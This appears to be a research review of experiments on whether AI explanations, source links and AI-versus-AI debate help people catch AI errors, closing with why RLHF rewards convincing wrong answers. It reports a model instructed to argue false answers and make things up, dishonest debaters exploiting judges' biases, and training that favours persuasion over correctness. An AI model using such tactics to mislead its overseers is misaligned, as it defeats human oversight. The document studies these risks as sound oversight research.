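The group tested its lessons in 120 Ugandan primary schools, randomly assigning half to continue their usual teaching. *Does the use of the Informed Healthcare Choices (IHC) primary school resources*, the trial's plan, describes nine 80-minute lessons on 12 concepts, with a textbook for each child. In the 2017 results, children who took the lessons averaged 62.4% on a multiple-choice test, compared with 43.1% in the other schools. Passing required at least 13 correct answers out of 24, and 69% of the children who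 took the lessons passed, compared with 27% in the other schools.

A year later the benefit had shrunk only a little. In the follow-up by Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020), *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, the taught children averaged 68.7% and the others 53.0%, and the pass rates were 80% and 52%. In a podcast for Ugandan parents, each episode told a story about a treatment claim, explained one concept and gave a second example. Parents who heard it scored 67.8% soon afterwards, compared with 52.4% for parents who heard ordinary health announcements. But Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, found that parents had lost much of this skill after a year, and suspected that listening had given them too little practice.

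These large randomised trials measured skill, so they are much stronger evidence than ratings of confidence. But the same project wrote both the lessons and the test, so the gains may be smaller on claims that children meet elsewhere. The total score also cannot show whether the children got better at telling well-supported claims from weak ones or just became more sceptical of all claims. It would help to know how often they accepted the well-supported ones.

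### Leaving the page

Readers can also leave an article to find out who published it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 students assess websites. One task compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. Most students thought the breakaway group was more reliable, and some historians couldn't decide. All ten fact-checkers preferred the Academy. They soon left both sites to see what others had written about them, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading.

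Lateral reading, which means checking a source by looking at what other sources say about it, can be taught. In a 2022 study of 499 American high-school students, classes that had six lessons in lateral reading improved more at judging online sources than classes that had none. The same year, Folco Panizza and colleagues tested a pop-up recommending lateral reading in a study of 5,387 people who judged whether social media posts about science were valid. The pop-up made people check more, but it improved their accuracy only when they didn't already know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally.

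Searching online to check a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, as Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024. The effect was strongest among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. When a false story is new, the people spreading it may have written most of what is available about it, and they are no more independent than Goldman's experts who repeat one another. Lateral reading works best on organisations that have existed long enough for others to investigate them.

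### Simple wording and checkable wording

Simple explanations mislead readers when the writer leaves out the information needed to check the claim. Natural frequencies are also easy to read, but they keep that information. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo. "The drug improves symptoms" is simple, but gives readers nothing to test. "Of 100 patients given the drug, 60 improved, and of 100 given a placebo, 50 improved" is nearly as simple, and shows that most of those who improved on the drug would probably have improved without it. If an advertisement claims that the drug helps six patients in ten, readers can recognize the exaggeration from the second sentence, whereas the first would seem to support the claim.

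Lessons and lateral reading also give readers a question whose answer can count against the claim, such as whether there was a comparison group or who runs the website. Mentioning the frontal lobes or replacing a technical word with a familiar one gives them no such question.

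## Do AI explanations help people catch AI errors?

AI models usually explain their answers without being asked. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado gets a paragraph of reasons with the yes or no, and often has nothing else to judge the answer by. To test whether these reasons help users catch errors, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

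### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. The goal is complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. Suppose an AI system draws a route through each of 100 solvable mazes, but only 70 of the routes reach the exit. A person working alone would solve 80. By tracing the drawn routes, the person can keep the 70 that work and spend their effort on the other 30. If they solve 80% of those, they finish with 94. If the system had only reported that it found a way out of each maze, the person would have had to trust it or solve the maze themselves.

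In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people use an AI system's help to judge whether reviews were favourable and to answer logic questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. People working with the system outperformed either alone, but they also did so when the system gave only its answer and a confidence score.

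*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result from experiments with mazes. They reasoned that people check an answer only if checking seems worth the effort. Highlighting a path through the maze reduced overreliance on the AI when it made checking its answer much easier than solving the maze.

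Fok and Weld's thesis accounts for both results, because a reader can test a path but not a set of highlighted words. They also applied it to 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not. In the remaining three it did, but so did people given only the system's answer and confidence score. This pattern fits the thesis closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so later experiments are a fairer test.

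### Fact-checking with a wrong explanation

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Half the claims were true. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, read ten Wikipedia passages on each claim and said whether it was true and why. Its verdict was right 78% of the time.

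Five groups of 16 crowdworkers judged the claims. The table shows how often each group was correct, first when the model's verdict was right and then when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy, model right | Accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Model's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
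| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with the model's explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with neither. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation judged fewer than half of the claims correctly.

People who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often said that it contradicted itself. One explanation rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then gave his place of death as Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial place as a cemetery in the Bronx. A reader can notice this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes.

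Compared with a one-sided explanation, reading arguments for and against a claim raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the model's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. The statistic d′ measures how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, if agreeing with a verdict counts as accepting it. It is 0.74 for people who read the one-sided explanation, 0.76 for those who read both sides, and 0.91 for those who read the passages. The opposing argument therefore made people more sceptical of the model but hardly any better at judging when it was right.

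One claim said that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The argument for the claim put him third, and the argument against it correctly put him fifth. Readers had no way to tell which number the model had made up. In about 42% of cases, people based their decision on which side seemed more convincing. In another 27%, both sides supported the same verdict because the model had failed to argue for the other. That gave readers a useful clue, but they would not get it from a model that could argue well for anything.

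With only 16 people in each group, the experiment is too small to show whether passages or two-sided arguments help more. It also used GPT-3.5, a long-outdated model that makes more mistakes than newer ones. The experiment still supports Fok and Weld's view, because people were best at catching the model's errors when they had something besides its verdict to judge by.

### Longer explanations and visible reasoning

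An AI model often has some internal indication that it may be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether readers can detect this from the model's explanations. They asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. To measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a right answer got a higher estimate than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

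People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. So the models had useful information that was missing from their explanations.

In a second set of experiments, 179 people read long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words), short ones, or a single sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations made people most confident, and the single sentence made them least confident. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations, scoring 0.54 compared with 0.57 for the single sentence.

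The wording of the single sentence mattered more, and people were less confident when the model wrote that it was "not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model that hedges honestly, by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not become more accurate, perhaps because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. An honest hedge is useful, but it gives readers no way to check the answer themselves, so they will still miss the errors the model makes confidently.

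Better-written explanations may not solve the problem either. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on 406 people who were checking news articles with an AI system's truthfulness rating. Human experts supplied the written explanations, which stood in for what an ideal AI system might produce. People found the system clearer and more useful with explanations, but their accuracy did not consistently improve.

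In the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, a model's reasoning trace helped people recognise right answers but not reject wrong ones. The researchers say that traces and one-sided justifications increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their figures, false trust fell from 47.3% when people saw only the answer to 43.9% with a one-sided justification and 41.9% with the trace. Since half the answers were wrong, accepting them at random would have given 50%, so none of the formats helped much.

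Participants judged answers less accurately when they said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said the trace hadn't helped, they accepted 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

Accuracy also varied with participants' own knowledge. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with a one-sided justification and 58.9% with the trace. Among those who said they already knew the answer, it was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. These subgroups are small, but the results suggest that a trace may help novices a little and distract people who could have managed without it.

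### Evidence that people can open

Links to sources give readers something to check outside the model's own text. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta got half of them wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

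The table compares these additions with those that Palod and colleagues tested. Each figure is the percentage-point change in acceptance compared with showing only the answer. An addition that makes answers easier to check should raise the first figure and lower the second.

| Questions | Added to the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explanation | +11.0 | +4.6 |
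| General knowledge | Links to sources | +6.2 | −10.0 |
| General knowledge | Explanation and links | +12.7 | −1.3 |
| Exam problems | One-sided justification | +13.6 | +3.8 |
| Exam problems | Reasoning trace | +14.6 | −0.2 |
| Exam problems | Summary of the trace | +5.6 | −3.2 |
| Exam problems | Arguments for and against | +7.3 | −7.3 |

Links and two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most. The summary of the trace also improved both figures, but by less. Adding an explanation to the links undid most of their effect on wrong answers.

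People's balanced accuracy rose from 44.5% with the answer alone to 52.6% with links, still barely above chance. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers seem more plausible than its right ones.

Most people (189 of 308) also never opened a link, and overall, people opened at least one only about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Some of that gap may be because more careful people are more likely to open links. The linked pages were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from chatbots.

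Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents in the same window, one click away. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. This time 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

All three groups saw the system's numerical certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and the third saw neither. Overall, people used 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones. Their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (a d′ of about 1) was almost the same in all three groups, so the explanations made little difference to it when the evidence was at hand. But the explanations discouraged people from looking at the evidence. Without an explanation,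 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one.

The experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped, because every group had it. The right and wrong verdicts were also about different claims, eight in all, and some errors may have been easy to spot. The 2026 doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the same experiment as a chapter, so it isn't independent support.

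People can also misjudge evidence they do read. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess from a document's style how trustworthy it was. Some found documents with statistics more credible, though they couldn't tell where the numbers came from.

### Wrong answers that give themselves away

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but its figures were 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

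People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. But people in Si and colleagues' experiment also caught errors this way, and 19 of Kim's participants said they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself.

Errors are easier to find in a specific explanation than in a vague one. If Theta had called Brazil "by far the most populous country on the continent", the answer would have seemed just as well supported, but readers would have had no figures to divide. Asking a model for figures and intermediate steps therefore gives readers more chances to find a mistake. This helps only with mistakes that readers can detect from the text itself. If a model invented a population of 300 million for Brazil and used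 it consistently, readers would need an outside source to discover the error.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People often use the same assistant for months, so they might learn how reliable it is. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by having students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. It argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions with some students, and for the wrong answer to all four with others.

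In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Students who had learned the correct answer after each question took the model's record into account. The model persuaded 67% of them when it had been right on the first four questions, and 21% when it had been wrong on all four. Among students who never learned the correct answers, it persuaded 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

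A user who never finds out which answers were wrong cannot use an assistant's track record, which Goldman considers the best source of evidence about experts. In an earlier experiment, students who received no feedback reported that a consistently wrong assistant made more mistakes than a consistently right one, but they followed both about equally often.

The model also persuaded more students when it argued for its answer in conversation (42%) than when it just stated the answer (17%). In the first experiment, which used a final question that students were unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

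When students already had firm views on a question, the model persuaded them more often if it was right. On the first question, before the model had a track record, it won over 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. When students were unsure, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong, which is a problem for lay judges.

Few ordinary assistants have instructions to persuade people of false answers, so these rates probably overstate the danger from honest mistakes. They are more relevant to a model that pursues its own aims or that someone has set up to mislead.

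### AI judges have the same weakness

Cai and colleagues found that plausible explanations also made the AI judges they tested more willing to accept answers about images, whether right or wrong. Adding a plausible explanation led a judge to accept between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when given no explanation. Adding generic text that didn't support the answer led it to accept only 10% of them.

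Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to packing in information. On average, these worked no better than a plain justification, and the techniques with the strongest rhetoric misled judges no more than the others did. Filtering out manipulative language would therefore not protect an AI judge. Warning the judges, or having them answer the question themselves first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

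### Do explanations at least save time?

Even if explanations don't make people more accurate, they may let them work faster. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people took 1.01 minutes per claim with the model's explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages, and were about equally accurate. Fok and Weld count faster decisions as an improvement in performance, so this is a benefit even by their standard.

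However, the model's verdicts were right 78% of the time. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading an explanation would have been right more often than the people who read explanations, who scored 74%, and would have taken almost no time. If speed and overall accuracy are all that matter, the case for reading an explanation is weak, and it gets weaker as models improve. At the acceptance rates Kim and colleagues found, people given both an explanation and links are more accurate overall than people given only links once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time.

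Explanations are less helpful than the passages when a person's job is to catch the model's errors. The model gets about 22 of 100 claims wrong. People reading its explanations would accept about 14 of those 22 wrong verdicts, while people reading the passages would reach the same wrong conclusion on about 10. Much of the time that explanations save is time people would have spent checking.

Si and colleagues suggest showing the explanation when it is likely to be right and the passages when it is likely to be wrong. Readers would then spend their time where it is most useful. But this requires predicting which explanations are wrong. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, so if it were used to choose what to show, readers would still see some wrong answers with only a convincing explanation.

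## Does hearing two AI systems argue help a lay judge?

People who caught an AI model's mistakes usually had something to check its explanation against, such as a contradiction in the text or a document they could open. In a debate, a second AI system is meant to provide this. The two systems argue for different answers, and a judge who may know far less than either decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), mainly as a way to train models by rewarding whichever debater wins. The training can work only if judges tend to choose the correct answer, so researchers have run many experiments to test whether people and weaker models judge more accurately after a debate.

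### Why a lie should lose

Irving and colleagues describe a user who asks where to go on holiday. One AI system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport takes only two weeks. The user might not have thought of either point but can check both. Their premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend a whole false story, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw.

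In some disputes, hearing two systems argue lets a judge test a claim by checking only a small part of it. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read one. The first system says the total is £500,000. It must then give a total for each half of the pile, and the two must add up to £500,000. If the full total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the second system picks out a wrong half. The first system must then split that half in the same way. After ten splits they reach a single invoice, which the judge reads. If the first system lied about the total, it must give a false figure for at least one invoice, though it can choose which, and an opponent who knows the true figures can lead the judge to it. If the first system told the truth, the invoice will match its figure whichever halves the opponent picks.

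Irving and colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can use debate to settle the same large class of claims as Shamir's interactive proofs. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge, an image classifier, had to identify handwritten digits from only six pixels of each picture. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when two AI players, who argued for different digits and could not fake pixels, took turns choosing which ones it saw.

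In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral and other contentious questions before an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, which supports the premise behind debate. But when another model compared the arguments side by side, it rated those that contradicted the debater's own view as better. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the correct side tends to win.

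Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is wrong about half the time and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy represents the common situation of hearing only one model's case. Beating it is a fairly weak test, because if one-sided arguments misled judges, a debate that taught them nothing would still do better. A stricter test is whether judges do better with debate than unaided.

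### Debating a text the judge can't see

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether reading arguments for both sides helps people answer hard questions about long stories. People who knew a story wrote arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, and others who had not read all of it chose between the two answers. Short passages from the story made these judges more accurate, but the arguments did not, even when a round of counterarguments was added.

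In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they could not read, while human debaters could quote from the stories. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single expert argue for one answer. The next year, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models and used software to mark which quotations came from the story. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly without help and 88% after a debate, while AI judges answered 48% and 76%. Judges were more accurate when the debaters' arguments were selected to be more persuasive.

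A judge who can't see the story can learn a lot from real quotations, so these results may not apply to questions where the judge and the debaters have the same evidence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when there was no such text.

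### Judges who have already made up their minds

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people held firm opinions. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, with scientific sources to cite, and the judge could question it over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

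The paper also breaks down the consultancy results by whether the consultant was right. The table uses those counts to show how often judges agreed with the consultant's position before and after hearing the case for it.

| | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right positions accepted | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Wrong positions accepted | 39.1% | 62.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.58 | 0.67 |
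| Criterion (c) | −0.01 | −0.66 |

A consultant raised judges' acceptance of a right position by 22 points and of a wrong one by 23.5. The judges could ask questions and the consultant cited sources, but the effect was almost exactly that of an explanation that only persuades.

Consultancy also left judges badly calibrated. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges who heard a consultant would have scored better by doing that.

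Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was only 5 points and not significant, because they improved somewhat with consultancy too. Rahman and colleagues also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o as judge was right after 69.8% of debates, about as often as people. This rose to 78.5% when it played particular participants and the debaters knew which participant it was playing.

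### Did supersonic airliners exist?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on less familiar topics. It collected 507 human judgements on developments such as quantum computers and mirror molecules. Participants chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy before choosing again. One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the government had banned them, and the false one was that it had funded research and concluded that such aircraft were not viable.

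The table shows how accurate each group was before and after. Each group had between 80 and 127 people. The last two groups later discussed the question, but the figures are from before that discussion.

| What people did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
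| Read a debate (before discussion with other people) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate (before discussion with two AI models) | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The rise in correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6% is the paper's main result and is statistically significant (p = .028). Of the 92 people in that group, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 changed from right to wrong. After consultancy, 16 people changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

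The gain is probably smaller than 16 points, though. Both discussion groups had read the same kind of debate and answered alone, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. That is a real improvement, but people were still wrong about four times in ten.

Carro and colleagues' experiment does not establish that the benefit carried over to related questions. People who answered a related question scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues say the benefit did carry over, because these people scored about as well as those who answered the question debated.

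Discussion with other people didn't improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, though their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Voting looked better. Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of the judges into trios who had read the same debate but never met, and counted each trio's majority verdict. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. The unweighted result after the debate is roughly what simple voting should produce, since three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time will have a correct majority about 63% of the time.

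AI judges did not improve consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not quite significant), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn. Carro and colleagues tried to make them more like the human judges by instructing half of them to hold false beliefs, but a model that keeps giving answers that fit a false belief may just be following instructions.

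Adding more AI judges did not reliably help either. In discussions among copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. The copies were rather like Goldman's experts who repeat each other. Discussion did improve accuracy in panels of seven judges drawn from different models.

### When one side uses rhetoric

A debater that knows its answer is false may try to win in other ways. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 human judges, who had not read the story, each read one debate and said who they thought was guilty.

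In most of the 68 debates, one side padded its arguments, used needless jargon, relied on a logical fallacy, or kept returning to the facts it had presented first. Each of these rhetorical devices appeared equally often on the truthful side and the opposing side. On average, they moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so judges named the culprit roughly 60% of the time when the truthful side used a device and 43% when its opponent did.

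The result only covers devices already known to sway an AI judge. Liu and colleagues first tried every manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if the device moved at least one judge towards the side using it and moved none away, and otherwise had it rewritten. Each of the four devices shifted verdicts by 7 to 11 points, but none of these effects was significant alone. The other side's speeches also stayed the same whether or not its opponent used a device. The debates therefore lacked much of what debate is supposed to provide, because no debater ever pointed out a fallacy or complained about padding.

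These judges named the culprit only about 51% of the time in debates without any devices, and about as often in the others. No group judged the cases without a debate, so we can't tell from this experiment whether debating helped or harmed. For each story, Liu and colleagues had also picked as the rival the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The paper attributes this difference to speaking order, but each of the four stories kept the same order throughout, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier to judge than the other two.

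Judges' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Those who gave the two highest ratings were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the same analysis.

Judges who spotted the device were no more accurate either. The 88 people who correctly said which side had used it chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they identified the culprit about as often (52% against 51%). In the terms used for jurors, they were more sceptical of that side but no more sensitive to the truth.

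### When the critic knows more than the judge

Code and logic puzzles make it easier to see when a second system is useful, because a program can check which answers are right. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), one model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and could give reasons. A judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

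According to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate helped mostly because judges rejected more wrong solutions, and they did not reject more right ones. The critic could point to a test case that the code would fail, or to a square in a puzzle grid that broke the pattern. Objections like these come close to the definition of a checkable explanation. The weakest pairs of models gained nothing from debate.

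*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, proposes that debate helps when the critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is alone. Debate kept a small advantage over consultancy even when the critic and judge were the same model. Part of the original, larger gap came from the wording of the judge's instructions, which had made consultancy look worse than it was.

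Adding a second debater is not enough to help a judge. Elasky and Nakasako also tested a version in which both debaters chose their own answers, so both could be wrong. Judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges who saw only the answers did at least as well as judges in either procedure. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports, from experiments that trained the debaters, that further rounds may matter most to weak judges.

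### What each judge could check

These results look less contradictory given the evidence the judges had besides the arguments. Khan's judges saw quotations that software had verified, and they gained 28 points. A failing test case gives a judge of computer code similar evidence. Parrish's participants benefited from passages of the story but not from the arguments.

Carro's judges could not look anything up, but some could draw on what they remembered. In the debate about supersonic flights, the truthful side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers from 1976. Its opponent argued that nobody could ban something that did not exist. A judge who remembered Concorde could tell which side was right. The researchers had required the false side to defend a sweeping claim, that reliable supersonic aircraft had never existed, which was probably easier to refute than the smaller lie a debater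 would choose for itself.

The detective debates gave judges the least to check. Both sides were told to use only true facts from the story, so they argued about which facts mattered. One story, about a stolen necklace, did include a telling physical clue, heel marks in a carpet, but the wrong suspect wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace. Of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. In another story, physical evidence didn't help. Even when a debater points out the decisive fact, a judge can still find a weaker one more convincing.

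This also fits the earlier experiments on two-sided AI explanations and opposing experts in court, where hearing a second side gave people little they could check. But the debate experiments differ in their questions, models and judges too, so comparing them can only suggest that checking is what matters. A better test would give judges the same debates with and without verified quotations.

### Flaws that nobody can find

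The invoice example assumed that the honest system knew every figure. Suppose it knows only that the total is wrong, because the bank statement shows that less money left the account. When its opponent splits the pile, the honest system can't tell which half contains the error. If a single invoice is wrong and the honest system guesses at each of ten splits, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching that invoice. Otherwise, the judge reads a correct invoice and sides with the dishonest system.

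Some long arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest one can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge always believes this objection, they will reject every long argument, however good. Ignoring it every time would mean accepting every well-hidden error.

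Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps. The other, the estimator, says how likely each step is to be true, without having to find a flaw. The prover then picks one of these estimates and argues that it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that step until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to check.

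Suppose an argument has 20 steps, one of which is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator can give every step a 95% chance of being true. The 20 doubts of 5% add up to 100%, so the estimator can consistently hold that the conclusion is false. To win, the prover has to show that an estimate is wrong. If it picks a step at random and says that 95% is too low, it will gain 5 points 19 times in 20 and lose 95 points the other time, so on average it gains nothing unless it can locate the false step.

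The drawback is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover some true claims. If all 20 steps are true and the prover knows it, an estimator that still gives each step a 95% probability is off by only 5 points on any one step, but together these small doubts make the conclusion look unlikely. The guarantee therefore applies only when a claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its steps. A true claim may not have one if it depends on a long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold.

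Both kinds of debate also rely on the judge to get the last small claim right. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, a tactic they call judge hacking. Splitting a claim into pieces can make this easier. A system attacking a correct total can choose from 1,024 invoices and needs only one that the judge will misread.

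## Why does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

An AI model can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes without anyone intending it to. Most chatbots are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people compare answers to the same question and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

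As *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains, the gap between two answers' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring one. In the most common version, a one-point gap predicts a 73% chance. Being correct raises an answer's score only to the extent that people noticed and preferred correct answers.

### What approval rewards

Suppose that the reward is simply the chance that a judge approves an answer. If p is the share of the model's answers that are right, and H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

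reward = pH + (1 − p)F.

Suppose a judge approves 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The table shows how many percentage points the model would gain from each of three changes.

| Change | Hard questions (30% right) | Easier questions (80% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points more answers right | +3 | +3 |
| 10 points more approval of wrong answers | +7 | +2 |
| 10 points more approval of all answers | +10 | +10 |

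Being right more often raises approval only a little, because this judge would have approved half of the wrong answers anyway. On hard questions, making wrong answers more convincing raises approval more than twice as much, because so many answers are wrong. In general, making wrong answers more convincing raises approval more per point than being right more often whenever the share of wrong answers is larger than the gap between H and F.

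The last row matters most because a model can make all of its answers more convincing without identifying which ones are wrong. Merely persuasive explanations do this, and they earn the full 10 points on any question.

The table doesn't show how difficult each change is to learn. On a hard question, the model may have no way to find the right answer, but a confident tone and a tidy argument raise approval on every question.

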